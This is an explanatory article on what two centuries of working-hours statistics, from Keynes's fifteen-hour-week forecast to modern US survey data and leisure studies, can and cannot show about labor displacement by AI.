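# What Historical Working-Hours Data Can Reveal About AI-Driven Labor Displacement

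## What do working-hours statistics measure, and how would displacement show up in them?

Working hours are the time people spend at work, usually counted per week or per year. Estimates reach back to about 1800, and governments publish new figures every month. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the average worker's year has shortened over those two centuries from about 3,200 hours to around 2,100 worldwide. The figures matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because of displacement, the economists' term for a fall in the demand for human labor when machines do the work. A large enough displacement should affect the hours people work, but it is less obvious how. Hours can also fall for good reasons, and a country's total hours of work can fall by a tenth without any change in the average workweek.

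### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The best-known forecast about working hours comes from *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, a 1930 essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Writing early in the Depression, he expected the standard of living in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times as high a century later. Much of his argument relied on compound interest. He calculated that capital growing 2 percent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a hundred years. Technical efficiency was also improving, with output per head in American factories up 40 percent between 1919 and 1925. He thought that within a lifetime, farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort people were used to.

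Keynes's argument that wealth would lead to leisure also depends on a claim about human needs. He divided them into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, and relative needs, which they feel because they want to be ahead of their neighbors. Relative needs may have no limit, but he argued that absolute needs do, and that once people had met them they would prefer to put their energy into something other than earning.

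In his essay, Keynes presented the fifteen-hour week as a way to share work. He wrote that people would still want some work in order to feel content, so they would try to make what remained "as widely shared as possible", and three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would keep most of them happy for a long while. His forecast therefore depends on everyone's hours falling together, which growth alone does not ensure. He called the other possibility technological unemployment, in which people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it, and treated it as a "temporary phase of maladjustment".

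The hundred years in Keynes's forecast end in 2030. *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) describes his essay as predicting both fast productivity growth and a much shorter workweek. The workweek is still far longer than he predicted. In November 2026, the average private-sector job in the United States had 34.4 paid hours a week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026).

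Still, Keynes is worth rereading now because AI systems can do much of the work of an office. He was thinking mainly of fields and factories, and many people moved into offices when those needed fewer workers. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* returns to his essay, whose prediction was "far off the mark", because AI could displace millions of workers.

### The same loss of work, three ways

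Three quantities are enough to describe what happens when a country works less. Hours per worker is the average time worked by people who have a job. The employment rate is the share of working-age people who have one. Hours per adult is all the hours worked in the country divided by all working-age people, with or without a job. They fit together exactly:

*hours per adult = hours per worker × employment rate*

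Hours worked per adult equal hours per worker times workers per adult, because the number of workers cancels. This is true by arithmetic, so any fall in hours per adult must come from a fall in hours per worker, a fall in the share of adults who work, or both. Economists call a change in how long each worker works the intensive margin and a change in how many people work the extensive margin.

Andreescu and colleagues extend the identity to hours per head of the whole population by multiplying by the share of people who are of working age (15 to 64 in their data). That share has stayed at roughly 60 to 65 percent worldwide since 1800, so it matters little in the long run. But the choice of ages can matter a lot for a single country's monthly figures. The headline US employment rate covers everyone aged 16 and over, including pensioners, so an aging population lowers it even if no one has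 lost a job to automation.

Suppose a town has 100 adults, 80 of whom work 40 hours a week. Together they work 3,200 hours, or 32 per adult in the town. If machines take over a tenth of those hours, 2,880 remain. The town can shorten every worker's week to 36 hours, which economists call work-sharing, or 72 people can keep working 40 hours while eight lose their jobs.

| | People working | Hours per worker | Employment rate | Hours per adult |
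|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 40 | 80% | 32.0 |
| Everyone's week shrinks | 80 | 36 | 80% | 28.8 |
| Eight people lose their jobs | 72 | 40 | 72% | 28.8 |
| Sixteen part-timers lose their jobs | 64 | 45 | 64% | 28.8 |

At $38.10 an hour, the average US private-sector pay in November 2026, a 40-hour week brings in $1,524. Under work-sharing, each of the 80 workers loses about $152 a week. Under layoffs, eight workers lose the full $1,524 and the other 72 lose nothing. The town loses $12,192 a week in pay either way.

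The last row shows that average hours can rise when people lose their jobs. Suppose the original 80 workers were 64 people working 45 hours a week and 16 working 20, which also averages 40. If the 16 part-timers lose their jobs, the town again loses a tenth of its work, but hours per worker rise from 40 to 45. Someone who looked only at the average workweek would conclude that the town had become busier.

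The unemployment rate, the figure that newspapers usually lead with, does not appear in the identity at all. It covers only people who have no job and are looking for one (or are waiting for a recall from layoff), so it can improve when people stop looking. Between November 2025 and November 2026 the US rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent. The share of people with a job fell too, from 59.6 to 59.3 percent, because about 2.2 million more people were outside the labor force, neither working nor looking. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics updates its population estimates every January, which may account for part of the shift.)

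### What a wage rise does to hours

The reductions in hours discussed so far were involuntary. Workers also choose to work less, and the standard analysis of that choice starts with a wage increase.

A worker who earns $20 an hour and works 40 hours a week makes $800 before tax. If pay rises to $25 an hour, an hour off costs $25 in lost earnings instead of $20, which is a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But the worker is also richer, since it now takes only 32 hours to earn $800, and richer people tend to want more time off. This is the income effect, and it is a reason to work less.

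To separate the substitution effect from the income effect, economists imagine raising the wage from $20 to $25 while taking away $200 a week. A 40-hour week still yields $800, but each hour off now means giving up $25 instead of $20. If the worker then chooses to work 42 hours, the two extra hours are the substitution effect. If returning the $200 leads the worker to cut back to 38 hours, the income effect is a four-hour reduction, and the raise as a whole has shortened the week by two hours. A worker with different tastes might end up at 40 or 43 hours, so theory alone can't predict whether a raise will shorten the week.

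The usual reading of the last two centuries is that the income effect outweighed the substitution effect, so as hourly pay rose, people took part of the gain as leisure. Andreescu and colleagues accept that hours fall as countries get richer but find the textbook account too deterministic, because countries with similar incomes differ a good deal in how long people work. They emphasize the role of trade unions, labor parties and legislation. A related objection is that few employees can get a 38-hour week just by asking for it.

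### Three ways to count an hour

In a household survey, people report how long they worked. The US Current Population Survey (CPS) covers about 60,000 households a month, collects hours for the week that contains the 12th, and counts each person once, however many jobs they hold. On this measure, people at work averaged 38.3 hours a week in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

A payroll survey asks firms how many hours they paid for. The Current Employment Statistics (CES) survey, the source of the 34.4-hour figure, uses the payroll records of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. It counts jobs, so a person with two jobs appears twice. *One hundred years of Current Employment Statistics* (Calvillo and Downing, 2016) gives the example of a salaried employee who works 46 hours for 40 hours' pay, for whom the firm reports 40 hours.

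A time diary records one person's whole day. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers phoned about 6,100 people aged 15 and over during 2025 and asked each to recount the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The sample includes people without jobs, so the diaries directly give something close to hours worked per adult.

They also provide numbers for checking the identity. Averaged over everyone and over seven days a week, Americans worked 3.03 hours a day in 2025. Employed people averaged 5.02 hours, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an employment rate of about 60 percent. The rate in the household survey, which covers a slightly different age range, was 59.6 percent that November.

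The average work week is about 38 hours in the household series, 34 in the payroll series and 35 in employed people's time diaries. Most of the spread comes from definitions. The household figure covers people who were at work in a week chosen to avoid holidays, the payroll figure covers jobs, and the diary figure includes days off and vacations. IZA World of Labor's *The importance and challenges of measuring work hours* attributes the gap in level between the household and payroll series almost entirely to such differences in concept and coverage. People also misreport their hours, but the errors roughly cancel out in the average.

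The definitions matter more than usual for AI because so much of the work in question is salaried. If an analyst uses AI to finish 40 hours of work in 30 and goes home early on the same salary, the payroll survey still shows 40 hours, while a truthful answer to the household survey, or a time diary, would show 30. If the analyst fills the spare time with other tasks, all three would still show 40. The surveys also differ when someone loses a second job. If a person who works 30 hours in one job and 10 in another loses the smaller one, the household survey still counts one employed person, now working 30 hours instead of 40. The payroll survey counts one fewer job, and average hours per job rise from 20 to 30.

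The household survey also counts a person as employed after any paid work in the reference week, so cutting a clerk's week from 40 hours to 4 does not change the employment rate. Firms can change hours more easily than headcount, and at the start of past recessions they reduced hours before they laid people off, according to IZA World of Labor. When demand for labor weakens, hours per worker may therefore fall before employment does, at least in an ordinary downturn.

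### Lost work or chosen leisure

Forecasters use the term transformative AI for AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition does not include working hours, and a transformative technology need not shorten them. Working hours in Europe rose in the early nineteenth century, while industry was spreading, and the big reductions came later.

Displacement is more closely related to hours, but it is not the same as working less. If laid-off bookkeepers soon find other full-time jobs at lower pay, both factors in the identity return to where they were, and the workers' loss is in wages. Keynes defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises when we find ways to save labor faster than we find new uses for it, and hours statistics record only the net result of the two.

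A fall in hours per adult can mean that people are richer and choosing more time off, or that employers need less labor and people are working less than they would like, for less money. Knowing whether the fall comes from shorter weeks or lower employment does not settle which explanation is right, because a shorter week can be unwelcome and employment can fall for reasons other than job loss. For example, the employment rate of working-age men has drifted down worldwide since the 1970s, from 80–85 percent to around 75, and Andreescu and colleagues find that by far the largest cause is young men staying in education longer.

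A fall in hours looks like the income effect if hourly pay is rising, and more like weak demand if pay is stagnant. People's answers to survey interviewers are another clue. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' October edition of *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported that 4.8 million Americans were working part time "for economic reasons", meaning that they wanted full-time work but their hours had been reduced or they could not find it. Another 22.7 million were part time for other reasons. By November the first group had fallen to 4.5 million, and 5.5 million of the 105 million people outside the labor force wanted a job.

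According to those answers, most short hours in the US today are not lost work. But the answers can hide lost work, and AI could make this more common. A 60-year-old bookkeeper who loses a job to software, searches for half a year and gives up may well tell the interviewer that they are retired and do not want a job, and the survey would then count their lost work as leisure.

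## How far have working hours fallen since 1800?

Andreescu and colleagues estimate that the average worker worldwide worked 3,200 hours a year in 1800, or more than 61 hours every week with no vacation. Today's average is 2,100 hours, equivalent to a 42-hour week with two weeks off. Europe's is around 1,600, equivalent to a 35-hour week with five weeks off. The estimates cover the whole world, with 48 countries measured individually and the rest grouped into nine regions.

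Annual hours per adult fell 38 percent, from about 2,100 to 1,300, while hours per worker fell 34 percent. The employment rate was between 60 and 65 percent for most of that time and ended near where it began. Nearly nine tenths of the decline in hours per adult therefore came from employed people working fewer hours rather than from fewer adults having jobs, even as farming shrank from 68 percent of world employment to 23 percent.

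By the same estimates, hours per head of population rose about 4 percent between 1800 and 1860, then fell 41 percent between 1860 and 1980. They have risen about 8 percent since, partly because more women have jobs.

### Rich countries since 1870

Economists who compared working hours across countries long relied on figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison lacked data for most countries before the First World War, so he used British hours for all of them until 1913, even Canada and the United States. He thought it was "probably a reasonable assumption" that hours had moved in the same way everywhere.

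Huberman (2002), in *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, used two older sources to show that British workers had unusually short hours for the time. The first was a set of reports from British consuls, whom the Board of Trade had asked to collect foreign working hours because it feared that shorter hours were making British industry uncompetitive. The second was a survey published by the US Department of Labor in 1900, which drew on more than 700 sources and recorded the hours of small groups of similar workers, such as the male cotton spinners in a particular firm. Applying British hours to other countries therefore distorts productivity comparisons. Dividing a Belgian factory's output by British hours, for example, makes Belgians look more productive than they were. With the corrected hours, Britain's lead in output per hour was much larger.

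Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, extended the series to 2000 for 14 countries. They took the interwar figures mainly from the International Labour Organization (ILO) and those after 1950 from a database at the University of Groningen.

| Hours per worker per year | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 3,483 | 2,841 | 2,229 | 2,404 | 1,851 | 1,547 |
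| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Australia | 2,792 | 2,214 | 2,186 | 2,023 | 1,837 | 1,797 |
| Average of 11 European countries | 3,191 | 2,774 | 2,223 | 2,155 | 1,871 | 1,572 |

The European work year halved. In the United States it fell by 39 percent, and most of that reduction came before 1950.

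These are probably the best long series for individual countries, but their coverage changes. The figures up to 1938 cover full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 on cover everyone with a job, including part-timers. Huberman and Minns used Danish data to check the join, and found that the old and new methods differed by only 17 hours for 1950 but by 161 hours for 2000. Some of the later decline therefore comes from the spread of part-time jobs, and full-time workers' hours fell by less than the table shows.

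The early survey also draws about three quarters of its observations for 1870 to 1900 from the United States, while Denmark has 42 and Sweden 21. The weekly hours for Denmark and Sweden in 1880, 1890 and 1900 are identical to the decimal, which suggests that one estimate served for both. The Dutch series rises from 1,709 hours in 1973 to 2,000 in 1980 and then falls to 1,414 in 1990, which is hard to believe.

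### Shorter days, shorter weeks and more holidays

A work year gets shorter when people work fewer hours a day, fewer days a week or fewer weeks a year. Huberman and Minns list weekly hours and days off separately. They assume that full-time workers had a six-day week until 1913, five and a half days from 1929 to 1950, and five days from 1960. Their data and this assumption together give a rough estimate of how much each change contributed.

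| Full-time workers | Hours a day | Days a week | Days off a year | Days worked a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1870 | 11.3 | 6 | 13 | 299 | 3,369 |
| Germany, 2000 | 8.0 | 5 | 42.5 | 217.5 | 1,736 |
| United States, 1870 | 10.3 | 6 | 4 | 308 | 3,183 |
| United States, 2000 | 8.1 | 5 | 20 | 240 | 1,932 |

(The totals are higher than in the previous table because they ignore sick days and part-time jobs. For 2000, the hours are the midpoint of the men's and women's figures.)

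Annual working hours fell by about 1,630 in Germany, with about 980 of that from shorter workdays, 415 from free Saturdays and 235 from extra holidays. In the United States they fell by about 1,250, with 700 from shorter workdays, 420 from free Saturdays and 130 from extra holidays. The breakdown depends on the order in which these changes are counted, because a day off saves more hours when workdays are long, but shorter workdays account for the most hours in any order.

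The three changes also came at different times. Gilmore, in *The working week in manufacturing since 1820*, dates the eight-hour day in most Western countries to the years right after the First World War. The usual week became 48 hours because factory workers still worked Saturdays. The five-day week spread over the following decades and was standard in most rich countries by the early 1970s. Long paid holidays are mainly European. Between 1950 and 2000, days off rose from an average of 26 a year to 36 in the European countries that Huberman and Minns cover, but only from 18 to 20 in the United States. They calculate that vacations and holidays explain 45 percent of the difference in annual hours between Germany and the United States in 2000.

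Looking only at the workweek therefore misses a good part of the decline. In Gilmore's data, the Western European factory week has changed little since the 1980s, but the factory work year kept shrinking until at least 2000.

### The fastest falls

Figures for weekly hours in US factories go back to 1830. The economic historian Robert Whaples compares two government reports from the late nineteenth century, which looked back over several decades. Together they put the typical week at about 69 hours in 1830 and 60 in 1890. Their estimates differ by as much as four hours in some years, and both rely on firms whose records survived. Even so, the decline was slow, at about nine minutes a year.

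Much faster declines came later. Wolman (1938), in *Hours of Work in American Industry*, identified two. In the first, the average full-time week in factories fell from 55.1 hours in 1914 to 51.0 in 1920. The distribution changed more than the average suggests. The share of factory workers with a week of 48 hours or less rose from 12 percent in 1914 to almost half by 1919. Wolman attributed this partly to competition for workers in the wartime boom.

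Working hours fell even faster in Europe in those years. Gilmore's average for Western European factories falls from 56 hours a week in the 1910s to 48 in the 1920s. In the Huberman and Minns data, the European work year shrank by a fifth between 1913 and 1929, after falling by only 13 percent in the previous 43 years.

Wolman's second episode came during the Depression. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, the US government approved industry codes that limited hours, on the theory that shorter weeks would create jobs. The full-time factory week fell from roughly 50 hours to 42 in two years. The soft-coal mining week fell from 48.6 hours to 40 in October 1933 and to about 35 the following April, a cut of more than a quarter in six months. The codes usually raised hourly pay enough to make up for the lost hours.

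Wolman defines a full-time week as the number of hours beyond which a plant does not normally expect people to work. Actual hours can be much lower when business is bad. Whaples reproduces a series in which factory hours fell from 48.0 a week in 1929 to 34.4 in 1934. In the Huberman and Minns figures, the average American work year fell from 2,316 hours in 1929 to 1,756 in 1938, then rose to 2,008 by 1950, reversing a little under half of the fall. After the war the American week settled near 40 hours.

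So working hours in the United States fell quickly once during a labor shortage and once when jobs were scarce. The two declines look similar on a chart of weekly hours, but the unemployment rate makes them easy to tell apart.

Whaples cites estimates that annual hours of labor per head among African Americans fell by 26 to 35 percent with the end of slavery. This was one of the largest sudden declines in working hours, and it was unrelated to machines or the business cycle.

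### Poor and rich countries today

Working hours can also be compared across countries at different income levels today. Andreescu and colleagues did this by combining time diaries collected in 35 countries between 2000 and 2025. Their averages include people without a job. The first two columns count all work that goes into national income, including unpaid work on a family farm.

| Hours a week, ages 15 to 64 | Men's work | Women's work | Men's housework and care | Women's housework and care |
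|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 37.6 | 25.4 | 6.4 | 29.0 |
| Middle-income countries | 31.9 | 17.2 | 10.3 | 36.5 |
| High-income countries | 28.6 | 20.8 | 15.4 | 30.9 |

Men work fewer hours in richer countries. Women work least in middle-income countries, where many have left farming and fewer have taken jobs in offices and shops. The average for both sexes combined is about 31.5 hours a week in poor countries, 24.6 in middle-income countries and 24.7 in rich ones.

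The housework columns show that hours off the job are not all leisure. Men in rich countries spend nine fewer hours a week on the job than men in poor countries, but nine more on cooking, cleaning and childcare, so their total is 44 hours in both. Nobody knows whether the total also held steady over time, because there are no comparable time diaries from before the 1960s.

Surveys of people with jobs show the same pattern. Employed men average 46 to 49 hours a week in South and Southeast Asia and about 36 in Europe. Andreescu and colleagues also cite the economists Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, who used labor force surveys from more than 80 countries. The economists found that higher hourly pay and productivity were the main reason for shorter hours in richer countries, which is evidence against a rival theory that high taxes are the cause.

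But growth does not always shorten hours right away. According to the statistics website Our World in Data, hours in South Korea rose dramatically between 1950 and 1980 and have fallen since the mid-1980s. In China they rose in the 1990s and early 2000s and then leveled off. Something similar happened in Europe in the early nineteenth century, and people in a poor country that is industrializing quickly may well work longer hours for a generation before they work less.

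### How thin the early record is

Andreescu and colleagues use individual survey responses from 1960 onward. For 1800 to 1960, they rely on industry surveys, mostly of manufacturing, and on other historians' compilations, including Gilmore's and the Huberman and Minns series.

Gilmore's compilation has about 4,300 observations, but only 93 are from before 1870, all from Western Europe or the group of countries that includes the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It has no data for South and Southeast Asia before the 1950s, and most of its figures for sub-Saharan Africa before the 1980s are for white men in South Africa. The world average for 1800 is therefore largely an estimate of how long farmers worked in places with no data from that time.

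Relying on factory hours would matter less if other workers kept similar hours. Andreescu and colleagues found that, since 1960, weekly hours inside and outside manufacturing have usually differed by only an hour or two. This is less reassuring about 1800, when most workers farmed. In the United States, for example, the factory week shortened by about 13 percent between 1830 and 1890. Yet Robert Margo, an economic historian cited by Whaples, estimates that annual hours across the whole economy probably rose by around 10 percent over the nineteenth century, because people left seasonal farm work for year-round jobs.

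The size of the measured decline also depends on the starting date. According to Gilmore, several studies, mostly of Britain, find that urban workers before the Industrial Revolution worked long days but only about 150 to 200 days a year. At 10 to 12 hours a day, that is 1,500 to 2,400 hours a year, close to the world average now. During the Industrial Revolution, the number of working days rose to more than 300 a year, so a series that began in 1800 or 1870 would start near a peak, at least for Britain. Estimates for the eighteenth century are even less reliable than those for the nineteenth, but part of the decline may be a return to earlier hours.

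The broad fall is still not in doubt, since every series shows weekly hours in Western factories dropping from about 60 to about 40. Global figures for years before 1960 are much less reliable, as is any conclusion that depends on their exact size.

### How much of the gain went to leisure?

Economists summarize the link between productivity and working time with the hours elasticity, which is the percentage change in hours that goes with a one percent rise in output per hour. Andreescu and colleagues estimated it by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the two quantities:

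*log(hours per worker) = a + b × log(output per hour)*

The slope *b* is the elasticity. Comparing all territories and years with one another gives an estimate of −0.13, while comparing each territory only with its own past gives −0.18. The study's central estimate is −0.15, so hours fall by 0.15 percent when output per hour rises by one percent.

Hours worked per adult fell by 38 percent between 1800 and 2025. Output per hour in the world rose about 24-fold over the same period, from €0.70 to €16 in today's prices. An elasticity of hours with respect to output per hour of −0.15 implies the same 38 percent fall, since 24 to the power of −0.15 is 0.62.

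Andreescu and colleagues conclude that people took 35 to 40 percent of the productivity gain as leisure and the rest as extra production. They reason that output per head would have grown 24-fold if hours had stayed the same, but it grew only 15-fold, a shortfall of 38 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but calling the result a share of the gain is misleading, because it always equals the percentage fall in hours, however much productivity grew. If output per hour had only doubled while hours fell by the same 38 percent, output per head would have risen by just 24 percent. People would have taken most of the gain as leisure, but the formula would still give 38 percent.

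Because growth compounds, it makes more sense to compare growth rates, using logarithms. A 24-fold increase in output per hour is about 4.6 doublings. Output per head doubled 3.9 times, and shorter hours account for the remaining 0.7. On this measure, people took about 15 percent of two centuries of growth as free time and 85 percent as goods and services. The free-time share necessarily matches the size of the elasticity, −0.15. At that elasticity, a doubling of output per hour goes with a cut in hours of about 10 percent, or four hours from a 40-hour week.

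The −0.15 slope has a standard error of only 0.001, but this is not a reliable measure of its precision. The regression's 12,882 observations include a value for each of 57 territories in each of 226 years, far more than there are surveys to support. Errors in hours could also bias the slope, because output per hour is output divided by hours. If someone overestimates hours in India in 1850, for example, the same error lowers India's productivity, and together the two errors can create a negative slope where none may exist. Huberman and Minns raise this problem about their own estimates. The bias here is probably small, since productivity in the data ranges from less than a euro an hour to almost sixty, and errors in hours cannot be anywhere near that large.

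Independent evidence gives a similar number for the early period. In the firm-level survey for 1870 to 1900, Huberman and Minns found that a 10 percent higher wage was associated with a workweek about 1 percent, or 35 minutes, shorter. This is an elasticity of about −0.1 for weekly hours alone, not counting any extra days off.

The relationship has weakened since then. Andreescu and colleagues estimate an elasticity of only −0.08 for the years after 1980. Gilmore found that the factory week shortens quickly as countries grow richer until income per head reaches about $20,000, and then stays around 40 hours. A single elasticity for two centuries averages a period when hours responded strongly to growth with a recent one when they responded much less.

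Andreescu and colleagues call their estimate a "political" elasticity because they think it mainly reflects workers' bargaining power rather than individual choice. The main reduction in hours, from 1860 to 1980, coincided with the rise of the labor movement, and the earlier increase in European hours came when workers had little power to resist. Output per hour is now practically the same in the United States, Germany, France and Sweden, but Americans work longer, and their extra hours account for all of the US lead in income per head over the other three. If productivity alone determined hours, the four countries should have similar work years.

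The comparison with Europe is the strongest part of the argument. The timing is weaker evidence because productivity growth also sped up after 1910, which would have given workers more reason to want time off even without unions. Andreescu and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the period since 1980, which is that an extra free hour may be worth less to someone who works 40 hours a week than to someone who works 60. They also point out that self-employed people's hours have moved in the same direction as employees' hours, which they take as a sign that social norms matter. It could equally mean that many people wanted to work less as they got richer, since a self-employed shopkeeper has no boss to bargain with.

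## Did working hours really stop falling?

In the United States, the average job's hours and the average work year both kept shrinking for decades after the war, and in Western Europe the decline never stopped. The usual account, that the American workweek fell to about 40 hours by the 1940s and has stayed there since, is a fair description of a typical full-time employee. Hours per American adult held roughly steady for half a century, but only because women took on about as much paid work as men gave up.

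### The American plateau, series by series

Most of the evidence for a plateau comes from the household survey. The average week of people at work has stayed a little under 40 hours for decades, and the typical week has hardly changed. Using this survey, Lee, Park and Shin (2024) found in *Where Are the Workers?* that the median working man reported exactly 40 hours a week in 2007, 2013, 2019 and 2022, as did the man at the 25th percentile.

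The payroll survey shows a different trend. For production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about four fifths of private-sector employees, the average paid workweek fell by roughly four hours between the mid-1960s and the early 1990s and then leveled off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also derives a broader series from payroll data by converting hours paid into hours worked. That series fell from 34.4 hours a week in late 1981 to 32.7 in the third quarter of 2023, a decline of about two and a half minutes a year.

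Shops, hotels and restaurants contributed more to that slow fall than any other industries. The average retail week fell from 32.6 hours to 28.9. Many states repealed laws that kept stores closed on Sundays, malls stayed open longer, and employers hired part-timers to cover the extra hours. A store that hires two students for Sundays lowers the average workweek even if no one's hours are cut.

Annual hours reflect vacations as well as the length of the workweek. In the Penn World Table, a database of national accounts, the American work year fell 10 percent, from about 1,990 hours in 1950 to 1,790 in 2023. Nearly all of that decline came before the early 1980s. According to Lee and colleagues, hours per worker fell from over 2,000 a year in the 1950s to 1,770 in 1982, or roughly 0.4 percent a year, and have had no trend since.

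The trend in the 1940s is unclear. *America Is Still Working*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports, using census data, that annual hours per worker fell by 9 percent between 1939 and 1959, mostly because workweeks got shorter. But the Huberman and Minns series rises between 1938, a recession year, and 1950, so the trend depends heavily on the starting year.

### How unusual is the United States?

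In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2016) find that, across countries and over the long run, working hours fall by a little under half a percent a year, which roughly halves them in 150 years. They attribute this trend to an income effect slightly stronger than the substitution effect. They call the postwar United States "a striking exception" and argue that economists have been wrong to base their theories on it.

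The World Economic Forum's *How much will you work in the future?* (2016), a column on the same data, reports that postwar working hours fell by about 1 percent a year in France and Germany and by 0.45 percent a year across a wider set of rich countries. At 0.45 percent, a 40-hour week shrinks by about 11 minutes in the first year and reaches about 32 hours after 50 years.

The Huberman and Minns figures allow a rough check. The table converts their annual hours per worker into average rates of decline.

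| Fall in hours per worker, percent a year | 1870–1950 | 1950–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Germany | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| United States | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Australia | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average of 11 European countries | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Before 1950, American working hours fell at about the European rate. Afterwards they nearly stopped falling, while Germany's fell more than twice as fast as before. The data include part-time jobs from 1950 on, but that cannot explain a gap this wide.

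Australian hours also fell slowly after 1950, so the exception is not quite unique. Across all countries with postwar data, hours fell by an average of about 0.34 percent a year, so the half-percent rule depends somewhat on the choice of countries. The European decline has also slowed. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) study *Dissecting the Decline in Average Hours Worked in Europe* (Astinova, Duval and colleagues, 2024) notes that the decline has flattened in several large economies. It also notes that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had pointed to a slowdown from the 1980s, when governments and unions stopped cutting the standard week.

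The United States and Europe therefore do differ, but describing American hours as flat and European hours as falling overstates the difference. American hours per worker fell after the war, at close to the normal rate until about 1980. Boppart and Krusell's statement that postwar American hours have shown no net decrease fits hours per adult much better than hours per worker.

### Women's paid work and men's

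Ramey and Francis (2009) estimated how many hours Americans of each sex and age group worked for pay over the twentieth century. Their averages include people with no job. For 1940 onward they used censuses and the household survey. For earlier years they had only employment rates by group, so they divided an estimate of the whole economy's hours among the groups, assuming that each group's workweek was as long, relative to the average, as in 1940.

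| Weekly hours of paid work per person | 1900 | 1950 | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 14 and over | 27.7 | 22.3 | 20.4 | 23.0 |
| Men aged 14 and over | 44.8 | 34.4 | 26.7 | 27.3 |
| Women aged 14 and over | 9.6 | 10.6 | 14.6 | 18.9 |
| Men aged 25 to 54 | 49.4 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 36.8 |
| Women aged 25 to 54 | 7.9 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 26.1 |

Between 1950 and 2005, American men's hours fell by about seven a week and women's rose by about eight, so the average for everyone barely moved. A reader who saw only the average in the top row would miss both changes.

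Much of the decline in men's hours was among the youngest and oldest. Men aged 65 and over averaged 16.4 hours a week in 1950 and 5.8 in 2005, mostly because more of them had retired. Average weekly hours fell by less than five for men aged 25 to 54 and rose by almost fourteen for women of the same age. Across both sexes, Americans in that age range averaged nearly five hours more paid work a week in 2005 than in 1950.

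Women's entry into paid work also helps explain why the measures disagree. Women with jobs work shorter weeks than men on average, so their entry tended to lower hours per worker. But it raised hours per adult, because these women had previously done no paid work.

A rise like this can happen only once. Women's hours per person peaked at 19.3 a week in Ramey and Francis's figures for 2000, and hours per adult have since fallen. Lee and colleagues, who count people aged 25 and over, put them at 1,278 a year in 2007, 1,229 in 2019 and 1,193 in 2022. By this measure the plateau has ended, with hours down almost 7 percent in fifteen years, though part of the fall reflects an older population with more retirees.

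### Did leisure grow?

People can gain free time while their paid hours hold steady if they do less work at home. In *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, Aguiar and Hurst (2007) compared time diaries from 1965 to 2003 and found that leisure rose by roughly six to nine hours a week for men and four to eight for women. Men gained the time mainly by working less for pay, and women by doing less housework. The working-paper version compares the gain to five to ten extra weeks of vacation a year.

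They used four definitions of leisure, each broader than the last. The narrowest covers socializing, recreation, gardening and pets, and the broadest covers all time not spent on paid or unpaid work. *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?* (Ramey, 2007) found that some activities in their data had changed category between surveys. They counted lunch and coffee breaks at work as work in the diaries from 1965 to 1985, but in 2003 they counted lunch at work as eating, and so as leisure under the broader definitions. Breaks at work took up 2.3 hours a week in 1965, so this change alone accounts for about half of the measured fall in total paid work. Yard work and pool cleaning also moved into the gardening category in 2003.

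Ramey also disputed which activities count as leisure, using two tests. The first is the home economist Margaret Reid's 1934 definition of household production as unpaid activity that a family could pay someone else to do. The second uses a 1985 survey in which people rated their enjoyment of activities from 0 to 10. Paid work scored 7.0, playing with children 8.8, basic child care 6.4 and yard work 5.0. On these grounds Ramey kept play with children as leisure but removed routine child care, care of other adults and garden work.

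| Gain in weekly leisure per person, 1965–2003 | Aguiar and Hurst | Ramey |
|---|---|---|
| Socializing, recreation, gardening and pets | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| The above plus sleep, meals and personal care | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| The above plus child care | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| All time outside paid and unpaid work | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The second row is the most informative because child care plays no part in it. Treating lunch breaks consistently and leaving out the garden category cuts the estimated gain in leisure by more than half. Reasonable people can disagree about whether feeding a toddler is leisure, but lunch at work should not count as work in 1985 and leisure in 2003. The smaller estimates are therefore safer, though they still show a gain of two to four hours a week. Ramey also confirmed Aguiar and Hurst's finding that less-educated people gained far more leisure than graduates.

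Ramey and Francis asked the question over a longer period and for a wider population, everyone aged 14 and over from 1900 to 2005. They treated leisure as whatever remains of the week's 168 hours after subtracting 77 for sleep, meals and personal care, and then everything that counts as work:

*leisure = 168 − 77 − paid work − school − housework and care − commuting*

For 2005 this is 168 − 77 − 23.0 − 2.7 − 22.2 − 2.6, or about 40.5 hours, compared with about 37 for 1900. Paid work fell by 4.7 hours a week, but time in school rose by 1.9. Housework fell by only 0.6 hours, because men did far more of it in 2005 than in 1900, which offset most of the drop in women's housework.

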